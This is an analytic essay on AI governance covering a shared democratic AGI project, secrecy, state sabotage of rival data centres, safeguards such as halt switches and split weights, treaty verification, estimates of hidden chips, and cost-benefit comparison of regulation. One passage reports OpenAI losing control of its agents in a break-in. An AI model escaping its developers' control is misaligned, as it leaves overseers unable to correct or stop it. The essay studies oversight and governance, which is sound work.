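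Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues instead for a project shared among democracies. A temporary monopoly would let the members slow down when AI began to improve itself, and even a few months' pause could be very valuable then. Each member would fear being shut out by the others and so would insist on checks that a single government might not accept.

The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the eight other founding members would together hold 15 percent. Major decisions, such as releasing an AI model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore decide routine matters alone, but for a major decision it would need the support of all eight other founders, or of some later members.

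The essay tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible plan, but its author has since become less sure, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people want. The project could also be bureaucratic and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. The proposal is strongest as an alternative to a purely American project, since it would give other governments a say in what a monopoly does.

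### What secrecy costs and what it protects

Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and the project answered that question well in secret. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. A small group could settle the question because it had the laws of physics to work with. Kokotajlo points out that AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a training run will produce. They have to rely on experiments and argument, which benefit much more from outside criticism.

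Classification would cut off most of that criticism. University researchers couldn't study the strongest models, and companies couldn't reuse the project's safety methods. An employee who thought the leaders were wrong could legally tell few people. The project would also have to decide whether to include the many leading researchers who are Chinese citizens. Excluding them would remove talent and some potential critics, and might lead them to work for the rival.

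Protection from theft is also valuable, because if China steals a model's weights, the United States loses its lead for that model and the developer loses any time it hoped to spend on safety. But a thief gains far more from weights and training methods than from a list of failed safety tests. A government could keep the weights secret and let outsiders read the safety case, which is roughly the compromise Kokotajlo favours. Some decisions about what to disclose would be hard, since a detailed account of how a model hacks power grids could help an attacker.

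### How a rival may respond

A large project could hide its decisions from the public much more easily than it could hide its existence from a foreign government. Everyone Harris and Harris discussed this with agreed that the project's electricity use would reveal it. Intelligence specialists said that splitting the computers among several states wouldn't solve this, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. China would therefore know about an American project from the start and would probably try to catch up and to disrupt it.

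Hendrycks and colleagues explain why disruption would be rational. If the United States built a vastly superior AI and controlled it, China would be at America's mercy. If the United States lost control of it, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the United States to keep control of the AI, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

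A state would probably start with spying and then move to quiet sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Putting the computers underground would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and the attacking state could sabotage the site before it opened.

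Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this threat will deter both countries from trying to dominate the other. But it could also start a war, because a government under attack may not know whether an explosion at a data centre is limited sabotage or the beginning of an invasion. When sites are secret, the attacker has to guess what each one is for, which makes errors more likely. Suppose three of ten similar data centres are training a dangerous system. A rival that can identify those three can threaten them alone. If it can't, every site has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous as far as it knows, and it may attack all ten or none.

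Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on how to classify attacks by severity, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Harris and Harris recommend nearly the opposite. They say a national project can't be secured without offensive operations against rival projects from the first day, and they acknowledge that this could provoke retaliation.

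Harris and Harris point out that China might sabotage a private American developer for the same reasons, so not all of this danger comes from government involvement. But a classified project whose declared purpose is a permanent advantage over China looks more like a weapons programme than a company that sells its models around the world does. A government that wants the security benefits of taking over could provoke China less by giving the project a narrower purpose.

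### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but asks how to make a centralised project safer if one happens. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once. They would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. A saboteur could misuse the power to halt training, so she also describes a weaker version in which staff request a halt and a separate team quickly decides whether to grant it. That version is safer only if dangers develop slowly enough for the team to act.

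She also proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress. The developers would bring it a safety case before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it access to new systems. Each step would need approval from more than a simple majority of the board. She accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model in time, in which case the project would have to stop. A single project could stop more easily than competing companies could, because no domestic rival could overtake it, though the pressure from China would remain.

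Employees inside a classified project can't go to the press without breaking the law, so internal dissent matters more there. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Someone else can present the case so that the objector stays anonymous. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that company policy teams filter what officials learn, so they would also have overseers talk directly to researchers.

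Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the project smaller. It could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with many companies that would adapt and sell them. It could also be barred from lobbying and from investing in the media. People outside the project would then have more expertise and money to resist it if its leaders ignored the board.

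Most of these safeguards still depend on the president and the project's leaders obeying them. A few in Forethought's international plan would be physically harder to remove. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that disable the data centres. Each founding country would also hold only part of the encrypted weights, so none could run the model from its own part alone. But the parts have to be combined whenever the model runs, and someone in the building where that happens could copy the complete weights, so the building's guards would have to answer to more than one government.

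## Hidden projects under an international limit

Guards from several countries can protect a data centre only if their governments know where it is. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, either could open its known data centres to inspectors and keep developing frontier AI in a building nobody else knew about. Such a hidden project would break the agreement, unlike the classified projects that governments can run when no treaty forbids them.

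Critics of treaties limiting AI development object that they stop only the countries that comply. A country that cheated could then be the first to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every kind of mental work), even if it progressed slowly. It would probably also take less care, because it couldn't ask outsiders to check its systems. The treaty would then backfire in the same way as a slowdown by one country alone.

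This argument holds only if a hidden project can find enough chips and good enough methods to build a dangerous system. The project must also finish before other countries discover it or learn to build such systems safely.

### The Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile such weapons, and then expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that appeared to do civilian work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. The treaty restricted the United States, which had given up its own biological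 weapons in 1969 and complied, but did little to stop the Soviet programme.

But the convention had no inspectors, and the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so a large weapons programme could pass for a civilian one. Frontier AI, by contrast, needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print those processors. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors would still have only a few factories to watch.

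AI is harder to limit than biological weapons in another respect. The Soviet Union's stock of anthrax didn't let it dominate other countries, but superintelligence might let a single successful cheater do so.

The Soviet case is good evidence that a government can hide a huge programme for about 15 years when nobody inspects it. It doesn't show that the convention backfired, because the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972. Without a treaty, it might have built just as many while other countries built them too.

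### Two proposals

MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, and in November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

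This limit is strict enough that nobody could legally train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 again, since that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using existing models, but the coalition would also ban research that makes AI more capable or undermines the inspections. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more of these openings.

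*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), would slow AI down instead of stopping it. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, the two countries agree to take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training better models under a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

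The main reason not to stop altogether is that treaties collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that Russia and the United States maintained nuclear arms agreements for a few decades before the last one lapsed in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A treaty that does nothing for 50 years would probably end with the problem unsolved. MIRI's team thinks the greater danger is that nobody will know how to build superintelligence safely even by 2040.

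### What inspectors would look for

Under either plan, inspectors would have to check that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare, and that nobody has large undeclared ones. They could check the known sites with monitoring equipment and visits. Governments would look for undeclared sites by combining chip sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use, intelligence work and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors would also count chips as they left the factory.

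The proposals rely on AI computing already being concentrated. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. They put the cost of the first monitoring hardware at under $10 billion and say each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more.

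Some of this hardware doesn't exist yet. It would take a year or two to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten, while MIRI expects the most advanced kind, built into the chips, to take years to develop and secure. Until then, inspectors could require owners to switch chips off, which is easy to check but wastes the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that research done now would make a later treaty cheaper and less threatening to national secrets. It also warns of severe political obstacles to inspecting small mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, so a limit on large training runs is one of the easier things to verify.

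Inspection also has downsides for the public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, compares the plan's monitoring to giving officials physical access to every file on your computer. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines, out of inspectors' sight. One of the plan's authors says it would still work without that ban.

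How much privacy a treaty can allow depends on what inspectors need to know. To enforce a training limit, they mainly need to know whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one, and they may be able to find out without reading anyone's conversations. But the AI Futures Project also wants to stop hidden projects from using permitted AI systems as researchers, which is much harder without seeing what people ask those systems to do. The stronger privacy rules that one of the plan's authors is willing to accept would therefore probably make cheating easier.

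### How many chips would escape

A member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but adds that nobody knows. Readers of AI 2040 quote its supplement on covert projects as estimating that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, if it started a year before the deal and the United States never got unambiguous evidence. One author notes that the median doesn't allow for later detection. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5 percent, close to the top of the range, because it assumes that China cheats as much as it can.

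The best evidence about chips that have escaped a control comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China through 2025 in breach of American export rules. It adds up the quantities alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for cases nobody caught and claims that may be false. A second estimate uses the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which Epoch AI combines into the figure in the table.

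| Source | H100-equivalents | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | Chips that inspectors would miss under a treaty (one person's guess) |
| AI 2040 | Median 1.5 million | Chips that China could divert before a deal begins |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million; median 660,000 | Chips that smugglers moved into China through 2025 |

MIRI's and AI 2040's estimates are closer than the table suggests. AI 2040 expects more hidden chips mainly because it expects far more chips overall. Epoch AI's median was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. MIRI's range is 0.05 to 2.3 percent of that total. AI 2040 assumes a total of about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the 1.5 million it expects to be hidden is about 0.75 percent.

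Epoch AI's figure counts smuggled chips, which are chips that American officials failed to keep out of China. These may sit in ordinary Chinese data centres that Beijing could declare to inspectors. Selling them isn't illegal in China, so American investigators get no help there. A treaty would give those investigators access to Chinese factories and data centres, though they still couldn't count on help if the Chinese government itself was cheating.

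Smuggling is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a treaty would miss, but it is a good reason to doubt that chips are easy to track. The public allegations alone cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators had found only about a quarter of the diverted chips, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Its estimate is also cumulative, and investigators often uncover old shipments when they catch a repeat offender, whereas a hidden project would have to go years without being caught once.

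Groups other than governments could also cheat. One of MIRI's readers asks what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up chips that no longer had a legal use. MIRI's author replies that few chips would become useless, because owners could still run today's models on them, and that few people know how to build frontier AI. The author still considers it a serious problem.

### How long a hidden project would need

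A project with fewer chips can catch up by using better methods. If it has a fraction $f$ of the compute it is trying to match, it needs methods that are $1/f$ times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, this takes

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln g}$$

years. With 1 percent of the compute, the project needs a hundredfold gain. That takes about 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, and 2.6 years if it grows sixfold.

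| Share of the compute it has to match | Gain needed | Years at 1.44x a year | Years at 3x a year | Years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 3.3% | 30-fold | 9.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 12.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 18.9 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

These figures are illustrative. In the first column, a project with 1 percent of the world's compute has more than 1 percent of what any single developer has, because no developer owns all the chips. In the discussion of thezvi's review of Plan A, one of the plan's authors estimates that a hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. By that estimate, it would match those companies after about three years at the middle rate, rather than four.

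The hidden project would then be level with where the legal developers were when the deal began. Under Plan A, those developers would have moved ahead, because the plan lets compute grow (which creates the danger of stored-up compute if the deal fails). Under MIRI's treaty they would have made no progress, so any further advance would put the hidden project in the lead. A small hidden project is therefore more dangerous under MIRI's stricter treaty, and its inspectors would have to catch more of the chips.

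#### What slows it down

The rates of three and six in the table apply to an open industry, in which thousands of researchers test ideas on many chips and read each other's papers. A hidden project has a small team, few chips for experiments, and no way to recruit openly. MIRI's author estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and guesses that if the best 500 stopped, progress in methods would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. Inspectors could keep track of 500 people. At a third of the current rate, a threefold yearly gain becomes a gain of about 1.44 times, and the hundredfold gain takes 12.6 years.

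Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project also expects a hidden project to take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two results come from different reasoning, but both depend heavily on guesses about how much a small team can do, so their agreement is weak evidence.

#### What speeds it up

A hidden project can also use other people's discoveries. Plan A makes this easier because it requires developers to publish their research, which is meant to stop any company or government from secretly training a dangerous system. Plan A acknowledges this problem and calls for regulators to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy or that only help someone with many chips.

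That may not be enough if good ideas need few chips. Early research cited by MIRI found that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. One commenter on Plan A believes that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on scale. Both claims could be true if researchers can invent most methods on a handful of chips, but the few that matter most help only in large training runs. In that case, a hidden project would know about the best methods but benefit less from them than legal developers would.

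The gap between MIRI's two thresholds is also exactly a hundredfold. If efficiency triples every year, then after 4.2 years a run at $10^{22}$ operations, which needs no approval, can produce a model as good as a banned run at $10^{24}$ could at the start. MIRI's treaty therefore can't work for long on chip limits alone, which is why it also restricts research. Its author admits that the team has no good definition of the research it wants to ban. Inspectors could partly make up for this by allowing only approved methods in runs above $10^{22}$, so that a cheater couldn't test new ideas at scale on monitored chips.

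A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and make it a crime to share advanced AI research with anyone who lacks a security clearance, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. China and the United States would also place officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replies that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe. Another commenter objects that if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know the method and could use it in secret. Keeping it from the public would stop lone criminals, but not the two governments most able to run a hidden project.

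AI that does research is the most serious threat to any of these estimates. The MIRI paper assumes that people still drive progress, and warns that inspection will become much harder when they don't. If AI systems raised the yearly gain to twentyfold, the hundredfold gain would take about 18 months. The 500 experts inspectors could watch would also no longer matter much. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model suggests that a treaty signed in a few years may face this problem from the start.

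### What happens when inspectors find something

MIRI's treaty relies on fear of punishment as well as on inspection. Its members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually destroy a cheater's data centres. MIRI's author thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would go to almost any length to stop it, and would demand more intrusive inspections whenever existing ones left them in doubt. That is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a government that signed under pressure and privately thinks the danger is exaggerated. Such a government is also the most likely to cheat.

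Evidence of cheating will often be unclear. AI 2040 allows for this by estimating how many chips China could take without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might well have suspicions but no proof, and Plan A has no procedure for that case. The critic of Plan A finds much in it about how each country could destroy the other's data centres, but almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement first. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's method for letting models keep learning on the job, and the two presidents shout and bargain until China gives in.

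The critic compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show both sides that a missile is in the air. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might instead be the conflicting judgments of a panel of experts. A government could then attack over a false alarm, or use an uncertain finding as an excuse to cripple a rival whose economy depends more on AI.

One author answers that the team debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thinks even this loose arrangement is better than no deal. The last point is fair if the countries sign, but a government may refuse to put its data centres at a rival's mercy without knowing what would count as a violation. A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying some smaller steps in advance, such as an inspection within 48 hours of a complaint and a temporary shutdown of the disputed site.

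Inspectors who find nothing can't tell how far an undiscovered project might have got. Some people have suggested to MIRI that the treaty's members run a closely supervised project of their own, with only as many chips as they think a cheater could have. This would show them how far a hidden project could get, but it would also mean building what the treaty forbids, and MIRI's author is undecided about it.

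### Comparing the cheater with the race

A limit may have helped even if a hidden project succeeds, because without the limit the same government would probably have built the same technology openly, in competition with others. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the open race ends in 2030. If a deal began in 2029 and a hidden project took 4.2 years, the danger would arrive in 2033. The limit would have allowed three more years of safety work, but the winner would be more secretive and perhaps more reckless.

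The author who commented on thezvi's review puts the chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. The same author thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or badly weakens by then. To see what this implies, treat the two as separate outcomes, which leaves a 40 percent chance that the deal holds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent if the hidden project succeeds, 35 percent if the deal collapses, 5 percent if it holds, and 30 percent in an open race. The total risk under the deal, in percent, is then

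$$0.1 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 35 + 0.4 \times 5 = 25.5$$

which is lower than the risk of the race. Even if a successful hidden project were certain to cause a catastrophe, the total would be 29.5 percent, still slightly lower.

The limit does worse than the race if the hidden project's chance of success is above about 18 percent and the chance of collapse is unchanged. It also does worse if a collapse carries a risk above 44 percent, which could happen if developers then began using years of stockpiled chips all at once. On these figures, collapse accounts for more than two-thirds of the total risk under the limit, and cheating for less than a quarter.

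The 10 percent estimate comes from people who designed the plan, and their scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. A real government might start late, hire too few inspectors or ignore a warning, and a few such mistakes would be enough to raise the estimate above 18 percent.

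## How to compare a regulatory design with the default

The AI treaty in the last example carried a 25.5 percent risk of catastrophe, which is high but lower than the 30 percent risk of an open race. Anyone who claims that a policy backfires also needs to estimate the risk without it. People often leave out this second estimate, or they compare a realistic version of one option with an idealized version of the other.

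### Comparing the real with the ideal

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, accused his fellow economists of seeing that a real market fell short of an ideal one and concluding that the government should correct it, without asking how well a real government would do. He called this the "nirvana approach", and many writers now call it the nirvana fallacy. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) explains his alternative: compare real arrangements and choose the one likely to come closest to the ideal. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) adds that by this standard a flawed situation isn't inefficient if the likely alternatives are no better.

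In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI lost control of its agents, and its staff misread an early sign of trouble. That is good evidence against relying on OpenAI alone, but it doesn't show that government inspectors would have read the sign correctly.

In *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978; later version in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, 1979), Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argues that market failure is necessary but not sufficient to justify intervention, because government might fail too. A company that wastes money eventually loses customers or investors. A public agency has no profit-and-loss account, usually has no competitor, and produces things that are hard to measure, such as safety. It therefore sets internal targets, which Wolf calls "internalities", and these can drift from its purpose. In the early 1970s, a businessman who took over the American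 postal service found that it paid postmasters by how many employees, branch offices and trucks they had. An AI regulator that judged its staff by how many models they reviewed could end up reviewing hundreds of harmless ones.

Wolf also points out that politicians get credit for passing a law and seldom have to make it work. But he says that whether market failure or government failure is greater is "in general, indeterminate", so each case needs its own comparison.

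The opposite error is to compare a real government with an ideal market. Someone lists the ways an AI regulator could go wrong and assumes that, without it, competition and lawsuits would keep developers careful. Even Demsetz may have made this mistake. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz's 1967 article on property rights "exemplifies perfectly" the nirvana approach, because Demsetz claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one.

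People who want AI rules can also compare a real bill with an ideal one. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, finds it puzzling that writers who fear AI disasters and accept targeted rules in principle so often oppose the targeted bills that legislators propose. A better bill should count in the comparison only in proportion to its chance of passing.

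### A procedure in five steps

A fair comparison can go like this:

1. Fix the baseline, which should normally be the likely future without the policy.
2. Describe the policy as officials would enforce it.
3. List the ways it could turn out, with a probability for each.
4. Value each outcome against the baseline.
5. Find out which assumptions would change the sign of the answer.

Circular A-4, a White House document, gives American agencies official guidance on the first step, setting the baseline. Hay and Xie (2023) compared its 2003 text with a proposed revision and found that both tell agencies to forecast the world without the rule. The forecast should include changes in the market, changes in other regulations, and how far companies comply with existing rules. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the White House adopted a revision in November 2023, then rescinded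 it in early 2025 and returned to the 2003 text. The switch made little difference to the guidance on baselines, since the two texts mostly agree on them.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, recommends comparing the alternatives with several baselines when the future is uncertain. It also recommends including in the baselines other rules that agencies have proposed or recently finalized. The baseline for a new federal AI law would then include the Illinois audits that begin in 2028.

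Agencies often ignore this advice. The Mercatus Center gave the baselines in 72 American rules from 2008 to 2010 an average score of 2.4 out of 5. Four rules had no clear baseline and 15 asserted one without evidence, which together make up more than a quarter of the total. Mercatus is generally sceptical of regulation, but *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a comment on the revision from within the field, also calls the barriers to carrying out best practice a major concern. Most of the 72 rules concerned familiar industries, and baselines for frontier AI will be harder to establish.

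The second step is mostly about enforcement. The Institute for Law & AI suggests asking whether officials can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the penalties deter violations. Certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If it caught one violation in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. The institute adds that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule, because it looks like oversight and burdens only the companies that obey.

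Berg (1985), in *Public Deficiencies*, objected that Wolf had treated government as a single decision process comparable to a market, when it is made up of several. A legislature, an agency and a court can each make an AI law worse, but each can also correct the others' mistakes. A realistic description of a policy therefore includes the chance that a court strikes down a bad clause.

### A worked example

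Suppose a legislature is considering whether to require a licence for frontier training runs. All the figures in this example are invented, and one point means one percentage point in the chance of a catastrophic AI accident over ten years.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence works | 35% | −2 points | −0.70 |
| Lobbying and weak enforcement dilute it | 45% | −0.2 points | −0.09 |
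| It backfires | 20% | +3 points | +0.60 |
| Total | 100% | | −0.19 |

The licence reduces the risk by 0.19 points on average, but it works as intended only about a third of the time, and the most likely result is almost no effect.

An answer so close to zero can easily change sign. Let $b$ be the chance of backfire, and suppose any increase comes out of the chance of dilution. The expected change is then

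$$-0.70 - 0.2(0.65 - b) + 3b = -0.83 + 3.2b$$

which is zero when $b$ is about 26 percent. The other assumptions have similar limits:

| Assumption, changed alone | In the example | Where the sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of backfire, taken from dilution | 20% | 26% |
| Chance of backfire, taken from success | 20% | 24% |
| Harm if it backfires | +3 points | +3.95 points |
| Benefit if it works | −2 points | −1.46 points |
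| Effect of the diluted version | −0.2 points | +0.22 points |

Nobody can estimate the chance that an AI licence will backfire precisely enough to distinguish 20 percent from 26 percent. The calculation therefore can't settle whether to pass the licence, but it does show that the diluted version matters more than its tiny effect suggests, because it is the most likely outcome. If a diluted licence gives hospitals and legislators enough false assurance to raise the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, the policy as a whole becomes worse than the default. In the terms of the capture debate, this would be a shift from weak to strong capture.

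The legislature could also change the design. If requiring independent tests within 14 days cut the harm of a backfire from 3 points to 2, the average benefit would rise from 0.19 to 0.39 points.

A positive result on safety doesn't show that the licence is worth having, because the fourth step should also include its other effects. The Cato Institute stresses the opportunity cost of AI rules, which includes the products and discoveries they prevent. If the legislature values avoiding a catastrophe at $50 trillion, reducing its probability by 0.19 percentage points is worth $95 billion. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a licence that reduced it by 0.1% for one year would cost about that much. A legislator could therefore reject the licence without believing that it makes anyone less safe. Legislators who count human extinction as far worse than a $50 trillion loss will accept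 a much higher cost.

### Adding a hurried law to the baseline

The example assumed that the legislature would pass nothing else. Suppose instead that the risk without the licence is 10 points, but there is a 30 percent chance that a smaller disaster leads to a hurried law that adds 2 points. The average risk without the licence becomes 10.6 points.

The licence deserves credit for the difference only if it makes the hurried law less likely, because a disaster might produce the same panic in a country that already has a licence.

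| What the licence does to the later law | Risk without the licence | Risk with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a hurried law | 10.60 | 9.81 | 0.79 lower |
| Leaves a hurried law equally likely | 10.60 | 10.41 | 0.19 lower |
| Raises the chance of a hurried law to 40% | 10.60 | 10.61 | 0.01 higher |
| Prevents a careful law that would cut 2 points | 9.40 | 9.81 | 0.41 higher |

If the licence failed in public, voters might conclude that the rules had been too gentle, which could raise the chance of a hurried law. More plausibly, the licence would give officials staff and experience, so that a law passed after a disaster would be less clumsy. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for the second effect in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. They expect an unprepared government to overreact and regulate incompetently once the danger is obvious. They don't estimate how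 much preparation would help.

### What past regulation can tell us

History is the obvious source for estimating the probability that regulation will backfire. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), argues that governments respond to well-organised groups and to their own short-term and military interests. He expects governments to overregulate harmless uses of AI while promoting the most dangerous ones.

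Tabarrok has defended this view by citing the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for, but other people used them for their own ends, including to delay clean energy. By the White House's count, the full studies took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Tabarrok also thinks that people who campaign for one sensible AI rule make the public more afraid of AI in general, which helps politicians pass foolish rules.

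Critics reply that he chose cases that support his view. The same government passed the Clean Air Act and banned leaded petrol. To use history as a base rate, he would have to show that failures are more common than successes, or that the failures resemble AI more closely. Staying out of the debate also wouldn't stop other people from campaigning for bad AI rules.

The critics are right that ten notorious failures are almost no evidence of how often rules fail, since American agencies issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year. But a longer list of successes would have the same problem, and both lists leave out cases that nobody notices. People forget that petrol used to contain lead, and they never hear about a medicine that a rule kept off the market. Estimating a base rate would require a sample of rules chosen before anyone knew the results, and a credible default for each. In the worked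 example, the answer depended on whether the chance of backfire was above or below 26 percent, and a handful of famous cases can't provide an estimate nearly that precise.

Tabarrok's account of incentives predicts that the rules that fail will be those that give organised groups a tool they can use for purposes the rule wasn't meant to serve. An analyst can check an AI bill for such rules clause by clause, without knowing the base rate of failure.

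#### Drug approval after 1962

The best-known quantitative argument that a safety law backfired is about American medicines. Since 1938, drug companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe, and they could generally sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object in time. A 1962 law also required them to prove that the drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effect in 1973. The number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated the default from the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market, which predicted no such fall. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines.

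Critics attacked both parts of the calculation. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries that hadn't passed the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, a threefold fall was part of the default, and the American law and other local causes account for the remaining factor of two, which is still a large effect.

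Peltzman also found that doctors soon stopped prescribing useless drugs, so a law against them could save patients little. The FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 makes this harder to believe. By 1984, the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and many of those had been on sale for decades.

The 1962 US drug amendments also show how hard it is to credit a law correctly. Congress passed them after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. But the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, so her success should be credited to the default. The disaster led Congress to pass a law that dealt mainly with a different problem. A law passed after an AI accident could go wrong in the same way.

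#### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments to cut production of the main CFCs by half, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

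A 2009 study led by Paul Newman of NASA estimated that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if production of ozone-depleting chemicals had grown by 3 percent a year without any controls. Comparing the Montreal Protocol with a world that has almost no rules makes the treaty look as good as possible. The United States and a few other countries had already banned most CFC spray cans by the end of the 1970s, and governments would surely have done more as the damage became obvious. Even so, it is hard to think of a plausible default that would have matched a worldwide phase-out.

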